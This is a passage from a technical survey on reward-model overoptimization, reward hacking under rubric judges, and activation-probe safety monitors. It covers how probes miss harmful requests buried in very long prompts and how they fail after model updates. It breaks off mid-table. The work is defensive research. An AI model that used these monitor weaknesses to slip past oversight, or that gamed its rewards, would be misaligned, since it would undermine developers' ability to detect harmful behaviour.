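Refitting wouldn't add knowledge the judge lacks. When the unadjusted judge rated an answer more than 90% likely to be correct, it was right 87% to 94% of the time on mathematics, general knowledge and following instructions. It was right only 74% of the time on computer code, which it reads without running, and 76% on graduate-level science, though the science figure is based on 49 answers.

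Other recent systems have adopted parts of the conservative recipe. In *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Wang and colleagues at Baidu (2025) sampled eight responses to each question from Qwen2.5 models, checked the claims against Wikipedia and trained a truthfulness reward model on the results. They found that rewarding only accuracy made models leave out facts they had learned, so they added a reward for covering a checklist of verified facts. Training with both rewards improved factuality in models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. However, they trained the reward model only on claims that Wikipedia supported or refuted. The claims they left out were probably among the most obscure, and the training data don't set a default score for those.

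*Features as Rewards* (Prasad, Watts and colleagues, 2026) uses probes on the activations of Gemma 3 12B as the reward for training the same model, so the reward draws on the model's own knowledge from the start. The full system made 58% fewer false claims. Only 10 of those percentage points came from the model making fewer false claims in the first place, and the rest came from correcting claims that other probes had flagged. The result is therefore stronger evidence that this kind of reward can teach a model to correct false claims than that it can prevent them.

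A more direct solution is to give the reward model the facts. In *Crossing the Reward Bridge*, Su, Yu and colleagues (2025) supply an expert's reference answer with each question, so the reward model only has to compare two texts. That works for exam questions, but most chatbot requests come without a reference answer.

These studies show that newer reward models make the kind of error Kang and colleagues warned about, but they don't show that the errors have the same cause. None of them repeats the decisive step of the 2024 experiment, which was to change only the labels of the unfamiliar examples and see whether the default changed with them.

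### Partly familiar questions

Kang and colleagues acknowledge that their account covers entirely unfamiliar questions, while many real questions are partly familiar. In their supervised multiple-choice experiment, even the unfamiliar group included questions that the pretrained model would usually have got right, because a question counted as unfamiliar if the model gave the correct answer a probability below about 70%.

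A reward model may have learned that a politician was Norwegian but not where she was born. If it is asked to score the claim that she was born in Oslo, it probably won't predict the average label for unfamiliar examples, because the claim fits what it has learned about Norwegians in general. It could give the claim a high score even if the claim is false. The AIME errors may have a similar cause, because competition problems combine familiar steps in unfamiliar ways, and a solution can look right at each step but fail to solve the problem.

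In *How do language models learn facts?* (2025), models trained on biographies of invented people gave false details about people they had not seen. They were less confident in these details than in those they had learned, which is consistent with falling back to a default. But the paper does not establish which people in the training data influence such a prediction, or how similar two people must be for one to influence predictions about the other.

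The default may also change as training continues. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) summarizes a 2024 finding by Gekhman and colleagues that models learn new facts slowly during fine-tuning and, once they have learned them, may make more mistakes about facts they already knew. The best-guess account describes a model that has not learned its unfamiliar examples individually. If training runs long enough for the model to memorize them, it no longer needs a shared default for them, and it might give a new unfamiliar question the label of the memorized example that the question most resembles. A conservative reward model could then give a high score to a false claim about an unknown chemist because it had memorized a true one about someone with a similar name.

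## Reward models whose scores are being maximized

If a reward model overrates a claim about an obscure chemist, the error does little harm when the model scores a handful of ordinary drafts, but more when a developer uses the scores to pick the best of a thousand drafts or to train a chatbot. In *best-of-n sampling*, a language model writes $n$ responses to a prompt and the system returns the one with the highest score. Reinforcement learning has a similar effect because it makes high-scoring responses more likely. With both methods, the responses that reach users are no longer a random sample, and some score highly only because the reward model overrates them.

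When a system selects responses to maximize a learned score, called the *proxy reward*, that score is high for every selected response, but the responses' true quality falls back toward the average.

A reward model that usually falls back to the average on unfamiliar inputs gives little protection when its scores are being maximized. Suppose that 1% of responses are unlike its training data, and that it gives an average score to 99% of these and an enormous score to the other 1%. A test on unfamiliar responses would show it almost always falling back to the average. Only 1 in 10,000 of all responses gets an enormous score, but choosing the highest-scoring of 10,000 random responses selects one of them 63% of the time.

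### Normally distributed errors

Let $V$ be the true quality of a response, $X$ the reward model's error, and $U=V+X$ the proxy reward. Suppose quality and error are independent and normal, each with mean 0 and variance 1. As in the earlier example of shrinkage, they then contribute equally, on average, to a given proxy reward $u$, so the expected quality is $u/2$.

The proxy reward has variance 2, so its standard deviation is about 1.41. The largest of 1,000 draws from a standard normal distribution averages 3.24, so the highest-scoring of 1,000 responses has a proxy reward of about $3.24\times1.41\approx4.6$ and a quality of about 2.3. The last column of the table shows the quality a system with a perfect reward model would get.

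| Responses sampled | Proxy reward of the winner | Quality of the winner | Quality with a perfect reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.2 | 1.1 | 1.5 |
| 100 | 3.5 | 1.8 | 2.5 |
| 1,000 | 4.6 | 2.3 | 3.2 |
| 10,000 | 5.4 | 2.7 | 3.9 |

Half of the apparent gain is error, but the quality keeps rising. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give the general formula. If the average quality is $\mu$ and the average error is zero,

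$$E[V\mid U=u]=\mu+(u-\mu)\,\frac{\mathrm{Var}(V)}{\mathrm{Var}(V)+\mathrm{Var}(X)}.$$

Gao and colleagues call this effect *regressional Goodhart*, after Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being good when it becomes a target. Decision theorists call it the *optimizer's curse*.

The winner's curse is worse when most of the candidates are bad. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) considers a change that makes a system worse by 1, measured with normal noise of standard deviation 1. The measurement is positive about 16% of the time, and in those cases the error averages 1.53. A developer who accepts every such change with a positive measurement therefore measures an average improvement of 0.53, even though each change makes the system worse by 1.

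Halving every score in the first example would make the scores accurate on average, but the same response would still win. The correction can change the choice when some scores are noisier than others. Suppose one response scores 3 with an error variance of 1, and another scores 2.5 with an error variance of 0.25. Their expected qualities are 1.5 and 2, so the system should choose the second response despite its lower score. Methods that mark down uncertain scores rely on this change in ranking.

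### Heavy-tailed errors

Large errors are extremely rare under a normal distribution. Fewer than 1% of values at least 4 standard deviations above the mean are also at least 5 above it, according to the forum post *When is Goodhart catastrophic*. The tail of a *heavy-tailed* distribution shrinks more slowly than any exponential. If the chance of exceeding $x$ falls as $1/x^3$, for example, 51% of the values above 4 are also above 5, and 93% of those above 40 are also above 41.

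With errors like these, expected quality can return all the way to its average as the proxy reward grows. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove this under conditions given below. (This is a different Kwa from the climate modeller.)

To see how it happens, suppose that quality is still normal with variance 1, but that the error follows a Student t-distribution with three degrees of freedom, whose density falls as $1/x^4$ far from zero. A response with quality $v$ needs an error of $u-v$ to reach a proxy reward of $u$. When $u$ is large, the density of that error relative to an error of $u$ is

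$$\left(\frac{u-v}{u}\right)^{-4}\approx 1+\frac{4v}{u}.$$

High quality therefore makes a huge proxy reward only slightly more likely. Weighting the normal distribution of $v$ by this factor gives an expected quality of about $4/u$.

| Proxy reward | Expected quality, normal error | Expected quality, heavy-tailed error |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0.8 |
| 4 | 2 | 1.0 |
| 10 | 5 | 0.4 |
| 20 | 10 | 0.2 |
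| 100 | 50 | 0.04 |

The heavy-tailed error also has a larger variance, 3 instead of 1, but that doesn't cause the decline. With normal errors of variance 3, expected quality would be a quarter of the proxy reward and would still rise with it. In the heavy-tailed case, the highest-scoring of 1,000 responses usually has a proxy reward above 10, but its quality averages about 0.4, so sampling only ten responses would give higher average quality.

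The theorem assumes that quality and error are independent and that quality has a finite mean. The error must be *subexponential*, which roughly means that when the sum of two independent errors is huge, it is almost always because one of them is huge. At a threshold $t$, the error's tail must also be heavier than quality's by more than a factor of $t$. In a companion theorem, Kwa and colleagues prove the opposite for independent errors whose tail shrinks faster than any exponential. If quality has no upper limit, its expected value grows without limit in this case.

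Developers often try to prevent overoptimization by penalizing the KL divergence between the trained model and the original one. This penalty can fail when the proxy reward is heavy-tailed. Suppose the original model's chance of getting a proxy reward above $t$ is $1/t^3$, and training raises the probability of responses above 1,000 from one in a billion to 1%. The average proxy reward rises by at least about 10, but the KL divergence is only about 0.15. If training instead gives responses above a million a probability of 1 in 100,000, the average rises by at least as much and the KL divergence is only 0.0003. The model behaves as before 99.999% of the time, so the average quality barely changes.

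Such a model exists, but training may not find it. Kwa and colleagues think it more likely that the reward and the divergence would both grow, which would allow real improvement.

A different penalty, the *chi-squared divergence*, would strongly discourage the trick. It adds roughly $\alpha^2/q$ when training raises the probability of a rare event from $q$ to $\alpha$, which is 100,000 in the example with a threshold of 1,000 and 100 million in the example with a threshold of a million. According to a comment on *When is Goodhart catastrophic*, Cassidy Laidlaw published a proof in 2025 that a cap on this divergence limits the gap between proxy and true reward, provided the two are sufficiently correlated to begin with. But under such a cap, the trained model can't become vastly more likely than the original to do anything, so the original must already be capable.

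Best-of-n sampling is unlikely to return a one-in-a-billion response unless it draws about a billion responses. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) proves that the proxy reward under best-of-n grows no faster than a power of $\log n$, and concludes that the method avoids the severe form of the problem. But the proof doesn't cover tails as heavy as $1/x^3$, and a limit on the proxy reward doesn't stop quality from falling back to its average.

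### Errors that depend on quality

Kwa and colleagues tested whether the scores of real reward models have heavy tails. They scored 16,000 texts written by a Llama model with Starling 7B-alpha, an open reward model, and the scores looked approximately normal. Scores on random strings of tokens were harder to classify. They also searched for text with the highest possible score. A model that produced the highest-scoring text they found 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of 13.35 from the original, but its average reward would rise by less than 0.03. If scores were normal, the same divergence could raise the average reward by up to about five standard deviations. These results are direct evidence only about the scores, but they suggest that the errors are light-tailed too.

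If light-tailed errors were also independent of quality, optimization should never lower true quality. Gao and colleagues found that it does, so Kwa and colleagues suspect that the errors depend on quality.

Readers of the forum post made the same objection before anyone ran an experiment. One commenter argued that a proxy usually fails because it tracks quality in ordinary cases but not elsewhere, a pattern that independent noise does not describe. For example, smiling faces are a good sign of happy people, but not in a world full of smiling dolls, and an expert can judge an ordinary research proposal but perhaps not one written to manipulate experts.

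Small departures from independence can undo the reassuring theorem. Kwa and colleagues give an example in which quality is normal with variance 1, and the error is normal with variance 4 when quality lies between −1 and 1 and zero otherwise. The reward model is unbiased at every level of quality and exactly right about the best responses. But the easiest way to reach a huge score is to combine a middling response with a large error, so expected quality never gets far above 1 however high the proxy reward goes. (Kwa and colleagues give the limit as 0. It should be 1, because a response with quality 1 needs a slightly smaller error than one with quality 0, and under a normal distribution that advantage becomes decisive as the threshold rises.)

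*Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) finds a similar effect for questions with right and wrong answers. Suppose the scores in both groups are normal, but those of wrong answers have a mean lower by $a$ and a standard deviation larger by $b$. Accuracy first rises with $n$ and later falls, because the very highest scores belong to wrong answers. The two groups' best scores draw level at roughly

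$$n^*=e^{a^2/(2b^2)}.$$

With means 1 apart and standard deviations of 1 and 1.25, the rise turns into a fall at about 3,000 samples. If the larger standard deviation is 1.5, this happens at about 7 samples. A developer who tests with ten samples may see only the rise in the first case and the beginning of the fall in the second.

Another reader objected to the word "catastrophic" because a return to average quality leaves people where they started. The post's writers replied that they had borrowed it from *catastrophic forgetting*, in which a network loses a skill completely. They agreed that the more important danger is that optimization makes things worse than before, but this can't happen in the limit if error and quality are independent. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) summarizes related results in which optimization becomes useless and then harmful as the error's tail gets heavier.

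### The overoptimization curve

Gao and colleagues provide the standard evidence that quality rises and then falls as a reward model's score is maximized. Because human ratings are expensive, they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters, the *gold model*, in place of people. They trained smaller proxy reward models on 90,000 pairs of responses labelled by the gold model. They then maximized each proxy's reward with best-of-n sampling or reinforcement learning and measured the gold reward of the resulting responses. The gold reward increased at first and later decreased, while the proxy reward kept rising.

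They measured the amount of optimization by $d$, the square root of the KL divergence from the original model. For best-of-n sampling the divergence is $\log n-(n-1)/n$, so $d$ is 2.4 at $n=1{,}000$ and 3.2 at $n=60{,}000$. The gold reward followed

$$R(d)=d(\alpha-\beta d),$$

which peaks at $d=\alpha/2\beta$ and is back to zero at twice that distance. With $\alpha=1$ and $\beta=0.2$, for example, the peak is at $d=2.5$, or about 1,400 samples. Gao and colleagues chose the formula using data up to $n=1{,}000$ and then tested it successfully up to 60,000.

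Independent normal errors can explain why the gold reward rises more slowly than the proxy reward, but not why it falls. Gao and colleagues attribute most of the fall to *extremal Goodhart*, in which optimization pushes responses out of the reward model's training distribution. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training data, the reward model may keep rewarding length after it stops helping. Consistent with this, larger reward models had a smaller $\beta$. A KL penalty didn't help in their experiments because it had the same effect on the gold reward as stopping earlier.

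Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, ask how the height of the peak depends on the amount of training data. In their model, responses have independent normal qualities, and comparisons carry information only about the responses they include. The best of $m$ normal draws is about $\sqrt{2\log m}$ standard deviations above the mean. With $M$ comparisons, a KL divergence of at most $K$, and a share $p$ of all responses relevant to a given prompt, the gain in quality is therefore at most

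$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}},$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of quality. Beyond $K\approx\log(pM)$, further optimization has no more information to use.

Aouad and colleagues tested this with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and much smaller proxies. The highest gold reward that best-of-n sampling reached grew roughly in line with $\sqrt{\log M}$, with an $R^2$ between 0.95 and 0.99. If the gain is proportional to $\sqrt{\log M}$, increasing $M$ from 600 to 300,000 comparisons raises the gain by only about 40%. For the smallest proxy, $\log M$ fitted almost as well, so the slow growth is better established than the exact formula. The theory also doesn't explain the fall after the peak, since its assumption of normal, independent qualities gives no reason for one.

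### Low test error and bad choices

*The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*, published in 2025, proves that testing the reward model carefully first may not prevent the fall. *Regret* is the gap in true reward between the best possible policy and the one that training produces. A low enough test error guarantees low regret, but for any fixed test error, some realistic data distributions still allow high regret. The problem persists under the usual penalties for moving away from the original model.

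The two halves of the result are compatible. In an earlier example, an error of 10 on one input in a million added only 0.0001 to the mean squared error. If that error is an overestimate for one type of response, a chatbot trained to maximize the score may produce that type every time, and every score would then be 10 too high. A test error below 0.0001 would rule out such a flaw in a type that makes up one in a million test responses, but the same flaw in a type that makes up one in a billion would add only 0.0000001.

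The flaw that an optimizer exploits can even be a pull toward the average. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) studies predictions used to choose among treatments. In one example, regularization (a penalty that keeps a model simple) biases the prediction for a very rare treatment. The model still has a very low squared error on past data, but an optimizer can exploit the bias.

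Suppose two common treatments have true effects of −1 and −2, both predicted correctly, and a rare one has a true effect of −5, but the penalty has pulled its prediction to 0. The optimizer picks the rare treatment, which is the worst of the three. A reward model that reverts to the average could cause the same mistake on a hard prompt. If every familiar response scores below average, an unfamiliar response that gets the average score ranks first.

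### A judge with a fixed checklist

Overoptimization also occurs when the proxy is a general-purpose language model that grades answers against a *rubric*, a list of criteria for each prompt. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B this way on medical questions, with GPT-4o mini as the judge. Every 20 training steps, they tested the model on HealthBench-Hard, a set of 1,000 health questions with physician-written criteria. Both GPT-4o mini and a stronger judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, graded the answers.

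The proxy reward and the stronger judge's score both rose at first. The judge's score peaked at 31.2% near step 240 and then fell, averaging 28.2% over steps 400 to 600, while the proxy reward kept rising to 72%. On science questions the drop was much larger, from a peak of 67.5% to about 46% at step 600.

The stronger judge can also be wrong. A constant bias in either judge couldn't make one score fall while the other rises, but a bias that changes with the model's style could. Yang and colleagues think this is unlikely, because the model's answers became more uniform and template-like late in training. Many rubrics contain stock criteria such as "well-organized", which a model can satisfy by adding the same summary to every answer. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses three judge models from different companies and requires all three to agree on each criterion,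 to guard against the bias of a single judge.

The peak of 31.2% is the best of about 30 test results, and choosing the best probably inflates it slightly. That might explain part of the three-point fall on the medical questions, but hardly the fall of more than 20 points on the science questions.

As a remedy, Yang and colleagues leave out a random 30% to 50% of the criteria at each training step, so that no single trick raises the score every time. Leaving out about half raised the average score over steps 400 to 600 from 28.2% to 30.1% on medical questions and from 50.4% to 57.4% on science. The scores still peaked and then fell. On science, the ordinary run peaked about ten points above the modified run's late average, so stopping at that peak would have helped more. But finding the peak requires a better judge, such as Claude Sonnet, which costs 20 times as much as GPT-4o mini.

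### Keeping to responses the reward model knows

Another approach is to keep updating the reward model. In Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning, $R=d(\alpha-\beta\log d)$, splitting the distance $d$ into $k$ equal rounds and training a new reward model for each adds $\beta d\log k$ to the final gold reward, if the coefficients stay the same. For four rounds, the gain is about $1.4\,\beta d$. Fresh labels don't remove the part of the shortfall caused by ordinary noise.

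Developers can also cap the scores, which removes heavy tails. Kwa and colleagues warn that this can introduce new errors. For example, a stock-trading system with capped rewards would get the same reward for losing a lot of money as for losing all of it.

*Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* instead tries to keep the chatbot within the reward model's training distribution. The reward model also learns to predict each next token in its own training responses. If the chatbot produces a token that has no support in those responses, the method assigns it the lowest possible value, and it leaves the value of all other tokens alone. A KL penalty is cruder, because it discourages everything the original chatbot rarely wrote, including responses the reward model can judge well. (Language models give every token some probability, so in practice "no support"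 requires a cutoff.)

The proxy reward model agreed with the gold model on 75.9% of pairs when the responses stayed within the supported tokens, compared with about 58% when they didn't. Unfamiliarity may not explain the whole difference. Unsupported responses became more common as training went on, so many of them came from a chatbot that had already learned to exploit the proxy. With proxies of three sizes, the gold reward kept rising under this method and ended higher than with a KL penalty or with ensembles of four reward models. All of these results relied on a gold model in place of people. The method also doesn't handle new kinds of prompts well, because there may be no supported response to them.

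Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, mark down unfamiliar responses when the system makes its choice. They train a small network $P$ to reproduce the reward model's internal features $T$ on typical responses. Its error should be small on responses like those and larger on others, so they subtract it from the reward model's score $\hat r$:

$$\hat r(x,y)-\lambda\,\lVert P(x,y)-T(x,y)\rVert^2,$$

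where $x$ is the prompt, $y$ the response, and $\lambda$ the strength of the penalty. They sampled up to 512 answers per question from a small Llama model. The table gives the percentage of correct answers. The network $P$ was trained only on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

| Selection rule | GSM8K | MATH-500 | BigBench-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest score, best number of samples | 79.3 | 11.5 | 17.3 |
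| Highest score, 512 samples | 71.5 | 8.5 | 1.7 |
| Score minus penalty, 512 samples | 81.1 | 10.1 | 11.0 |
| Smallest penalty only, 512 samples | 80.3 | 11.9 | 22.1 |

On GSM8K, the penalty turned a loss from extra sampling into a small gain. On the two harder sets, ignoring the reward model worked better than combining it with the penalty. Choosing the most typical answer may work somewhat like a majority vote, in which case it would fail on questions where most answers share a mistake. It also seems to favor answers in the expected format. Yu and colleagues describe a case with 1,000 answers in which the penalty moved the top-scoring answer, which was long and wrong, to 996th and raised a short, correct one in the required format from 976th to first.

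A more accurate network $P$ was a worse novelty detector. Larger versions reproduced the features with about half the error of the small ones but led to slightly fewer correct answers at 512 samples, apparently because they could reproduce unfamiliar features too. Features from a randomly initialized network worked less well than the reward model's own, with at most 74.9% of GSM8K answers correct at 512 samples.

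The right penalty strength depends on how reliable the reward model is for the task, which developers may not know in advance. *Best-of-Tails* (2026) uses the upper tail of the scores for each prompt as a clue, because a few extreme scores can dominate the choice.

### Close to the training data and still uncertain

These penalties all assume that a reward model is more reliable near its training data. In *Pessimism's Paradox*, Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026) report a case in which the usual signs of reliability conflict. They trained Qwen3-14B on AI-labelled preference data at three levels of conservatism, meaning how strongly the training held the model to its original behavior. They then trained each version further to raise its average score from three small reward models.

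| Conservatism | Distance from the reward models' training data | Disagreement among the reward models |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.175 | 1.80 |
| Middle | between the two | 2.03 |
| High | 0.163 | 2.09 |

The most conservative version's responses were closest to the training data, but the reward models' scores for them differed most. Sahoo and colleagues also conclude that this version did the most reward hacking, but that result is hard to trust. Their damage measure counts only the periods when the proxy reward has grown more than the true reward, relative to their starting values, and they report that it mostly had not. They suggest that conservatism increases hacking by making the model's output less varied, but their proof shows the opposite, and the measured variety hardly changed.

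The figures for distance and disagreement don't depend on that explanation, but they come from one family of models and three settings. Three values would be in increasing order by chance one time in six, so the reported statistical significance means little.

One possible reason for the conflict is that the distance measure compares each response with the *average* of the training examples. A response can be close to that average and still unlike every example, just as the centre of a ring is some distance from every point on it. A penalty based on this distance would have treated the most conservative version's responses as the safest of the three, while a penalty based on disagreement would have treated them as the riskiest.

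## Monitors and safety classifiers that read a model's activations

An overrated response does the most damage when something is maximizing the score. A monitor, by contrast, usually makes a yes-or-no decision about each input, so the score matters only in whether it falls above or below the threshold. A small drift in the scores may change anywhere from zero to thousands of decisions.

Many monitors for language models are probes, which need little extra compute because they read activations that the model computes anyway. McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) estimate in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* that their probe uses about a millionth of the compute needed to run a second language model as the monitor.

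### The default score of a linear probe

A *linear probe* takes an activation vector $h$ from one layer of the model and computes

$$\text{score}=\sigma(w\cdot h+b),$$

where $\sigma$ is the function that turned reward gaps into probabilities, $w$ is a learned vector of weights and $b$ a learned constant. The logit is $w\cdot h+b$. The probe responds only to the part of $h$ that points along $w$, so an activation perpendicular to $w$ gets the logit $b$ whatever else it contains.

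In thousands of dimensions, nearly every direction is close to perpendicular to the probe's direction $w$. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, calculate that a random direction in 4,096 dimensions has an average absolute cosine of 0.012 with a probe's direction. On average, therefore, only about 1.2% of a random vector's length counts toward the logit.

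The value of $b$ depends on the training data. If 1% of the training examples are harmful, the best constant prediction is a probability of 1%, which is a logit of $\log(0.01/0.99)\approx-4.6$. If half are harmful, the logit is 0.

Unrelated activations still vary a little along $w$ by chance. Suppose this variation shifts the logit by a normally distributed amount with mean 0 and standard deviation 2, and the monitor raises an alarm when the logit is above 0. A probe with a default logit of −4.6 then raises an alarm only when the shift is more than 2.3 standard deviations above the mean, which happens on about 1% of unrelated inputs. A probe with a default logit of 0 raises an alarm on half of them.

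| Standard deviation of $w\cdot h$ | Alarms if 1% of training examples were harmful | Alarms if half were harmful |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0002% | 50% |
| 2 | 1.1% | 50% |
| 4 | 13% | 50% |
| 10 | 32% | 50% |

A probe that has lost its signal may raise no alarms or very many, depending largely on the mix of training examples. Unless layer normalization limits their length, larger activations spread the probe's scores more widely and bring even a probe for rare events closer to flagging 50% of inputs.

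This calculation makes three assumptions that real probes don't quite satisfy. The first is that unrelated activations average zero along $w$. Real activations share a large component, so developers usually subtract the training average first, which makes $b$ the logit of an average training example.

It also assumes that $b$ equals the log odds of the base rate, which is exact only for a probe that has learned nothing. Suppose instead that the logits of harmful and benign examples are each normally distributed with standard deviation 2, and that their means are 4 apart. When 1% of the examples are harmful, the average example is close to the average benign one, so its logit is about −6.6 and the share of alarms falls to about 1 in 2,000. With balanced data, $b$ is still 0.

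Developers often choose a threshold that flags a fixed share of benign inputs instead of using 0. In the balanced case, benign logits have a mean of −2, and the threshold that flags 1% of them is about 2.65. That threshold also flags 9% of unrelated inputs, which is much better than the 50% flagged at a threshold of 0 but nine times the intended rate.

### Ranking and thresholds

A monitor can fail in two ways. Harmful inputs may no longer tend to score above benign ones, or the scores may shift relative to the threshold while this ranking holds. AUROC, the measure used for the robot monitors, depends only on the ranking. The table shows the balanced probe from the last example with its threshold kept at 2.65 and the same number added to every logit.

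| Added to every logit | AUROC | Benign inputs flagged | Harmful inputs flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0.92 | 0.04% | 9% |
| 0 | 0.92 | 1% | 37% |
| +2 | 0.92 | 9% | 75% |

A developer can fix all of these cases by moving the threshold. If both groups had the same distribution of scores, AUROC would be 0.5 and no threshold would separate them.

Reversion can begin as a threshold problem. Suppose that every logit $s$ shrinks toward a default $c$ and becomes $c+k(s-c)$, with $k$ between 0 and 1. The order of the scores stays the same. To pass a threshold $T$, the original logit must now exceed

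$$c+\frac{T-c}{k}.$$

If the default is below the threshold $T$, an input needs a score higher than $T$ before shrinkage to be flagged, so the monitor flags fewer benign inputs and fewer harmful ones. The ranking suffers only when the remaining differences between scores become small compared with the noise. If the default is below the threshold and alarms become more common for both benign and harmful inputs, this kind of shrinkage can't be the cause.

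### From synthetic prompts to real conversations

McKenzie and colleagues trained a probe to detect *high-stakes* conversations, in which a bad answer could do serious harm. They used about 8,000 short texts written by GPT-4o and activations from layer 31 of the 80-layer model Llama-3.3-70B. They tested the probe on six other datasets, most of them written by people, including medical notes and requests for harmful advice. GPT-4o also labelled these datasets, and the team removed ambiguous cases.

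The probe still usually ranked high-stakes conversations above low-stakes ones on the new data, with a mean AUROC of 0.916. But at a threshold that flags 1% of low-stakes conversations, it caught only 43% of the high-stakes ones. If one conversation in a thousand is high-stakes, a million conversations would produce 430 correct alarms and nearly 10,000 false ones. A deployed probe could do worse, because a threshold chosen on older data may not flag exactly 1% of new low-stakes conversations.

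On most of the datasets, the probe underestimated the stakes across most of the range of scores, which looks more like a downward shift of all the scores than a shrinking toward 50%. If the scores had shrunk toward 50%, the high ones would have been too low and the low ones too high. On a dataset about mental health, the probe also ranked the examples poorly, and McKenzie and colleagues conclude that it had not properly learned what high stakes mean there.

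Single words could also raise a score. When a user asked whether it was wrong to collect a food delivery through emergency exit doors, the probe classified the question as high-stakes, but it did not when the word "emergency" was removed. Similarly, noisy photographs of faces seemed to activate a network's features for wrinkles.

A little deployment data helped considerably. Adding 32 labelled conversations from the target dataset improved the probe's ranking, and with more of them the probe outperformed Llama-3.3-70B simply prompted to judge the stakes.

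### Long prompts at Google DeepMind

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes Google DeepMind's probes for detecting requests for help with cyberattacks. The team trained most of the probes on short prompts and tested them on prompts of up to about a million tokens, in which a harmful request came before, after or in the middle of a large amount of ordinary code. They chose each threshold using separate validation prompts, none of them long, and counted a false alarm on ordinary traffic as ten times as bad as a missed attack.

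| Monitor | Long attacks missed | Long harmless prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average over all tokens | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Attention probe | 87.9% | 0.0% |
| Attention probe, switched to highest token scores after training | 0.0% | 44.0% |
| Highest token scores, with 20 learned directions | 0.0% | 82.1% |
| Attention within a sliding window of ten tokens | 3.0% | 1.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, asked directly | 6.1% | 0.7% |

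The linear probe missed only 14% of attacks in short prompts. It fails on long prompts because it averages the scores of all the tokens. Suppose an attack has 200 tokens that each score +10, and every other token scores −1. In a prompt of 1,000 tokens, the average is +1.2. In a prompt of 900,000 tokens, it is −0.998, which is 0.002 above the score of a harmless prompt.

An attention probe takes a weighted average and learns to give suspicious tokens more weight, but enough ordinary tokens can still outweigh them. If each attack token has 148 times the weight of an ordinary one, the 200 attack tokens make up 97% of the total weight in the short prompt and 3% in the long one. (Kramár and colleagues describe this probe's problem as too many alarms on long prompts, but their own results show missed attacks and no false alarms.)

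Taking the highest token score avoids the dilution but makes false alarms more likely on long prompts. If the scores of ordinary tokens are independent and normally distributed, and the threshold is 4.5 standard deviations above the mean, a harmless prompt of 1,000 tokens has about a 0.3% chance of raising an alarm, and one of 900,000 tokens has a 95% chance. For the same reason, the best of 10,000 draft answers scored higher than the best of ten.

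On the same long prompts, the averaging probes' scores moved to the average for ordinary code, while those of some highest-score probes moved to an extreme. Neither the average nor the extreme needs to equal the constant $b$. The averaging probe has probably lost most of its ability to rank prompts, since ordinary differences between prompts can easily hide a difference of 0.002. For the highest-score probes, a higher threshold for long prompts might have solved much of the problem. Kramár and colleagues report error rates at fixed thresholds and no AUROC, so their results can't confirm either point.

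The sliding-window probe handled long prompts well without training on any. Training an attention probe on long prompts reduced missed attacks to 1.3%, but cost 22 times as much as training on short ones.

Kramár and colleagues also tested a *cascade*, in which the probe's score settles the clear cases and prompts with scores between two limits go to Gemini. With a good probe, the cascade had a lower error than either monitor alone and used Gemini for about 8% of prompts, although the error bars were wide. A cascade doesn't help when a diluted score falls below the lower limit, because the prompt never reaches the larger model. Developers who know a probe's default score on unfamiliar inputs could set the limits on either side of it, but the larger model would then have to check more prompts.

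### Old probes on updated models

A probe can receive unfamiliar activations even on familiar prompts, because developers change the model it reads. Very small changes do little harm. In *Same Probe, Different Numbers*, Khatri (2026) changed only the numerical precision and the number of prompts processed together. On identical prompts, 0.076% of the probes' verdicts changed, all of them presumably close to the decision boundary. The rate rose to 12.9% where rounding differences had led the model to generate different words, but in those cases the probes were reading different text.

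Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, tested larger changes. He trained linear probes on two models to detect harmful requests, high-stakes situations, private information and requests the model should refuse. He then froze the probes and updated the models in twelve ways, giving 2,520 combinations of model, probe, layer, update and random seed. *Quantization*, which stores a model's weights or activations with fewer bits, reduced AUROC by at least 0.05 in about 2% of cases. Fine-tuning did so in 43% to 54% of cases, depending on the method, and left AUROC below 0.70 in about 14%.

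The old probes became worse at ranking harmful inputs above benign ones, but the information needed to do so was still in the model. New probes trained on the updated activations recovered a median of 98% of the lost AUROC in the 42 cases Duan checked. The difference between harmful and benign activations had apparently rotated away from the direction the old probe measures. If it rotates by 60 degrees, for example, the old probe measures only half of the gap between the two groups. If the groups were originally two standard deviations apart, the old probe's AUROC would fall from 0.92 to 0.76, though a new probe could still reach 0.92.

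A turn of this kind brings the average scores of the two groups closer together, as reversion would. But Duan measured rankings and error rates, not average scores, so the scores could also have shifted up or down. In a targeted test, a map from the new activations back to the old ones, fitted without labels, repaired all 111 combinations that needed it. Because a repair counted if it recovered half of the lost AUROC or brought AUROC above 0.70, the more informative result is that AUROC for the fragile privacy probes returned almost exactly to its original level.

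Shire and Kim trained each probe on equal numbers of harmful and benign prompts, set its threshold to flag 1% of benign ones, and then replaced the model with a later public version. Their main results cover 18 combinations of update and dataset, with models of up to 9 billion parameters. In ten combinations, the share of benign prompts the probe flagged at least doubled, and in one it fell by more than half. AUROC never changed by more than 0.006.

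| Update | False alarms relative to before | Harmful prompts flagged | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, base model to chat model | 17 times | 40% → 79% | 0.917 → 0.911 |
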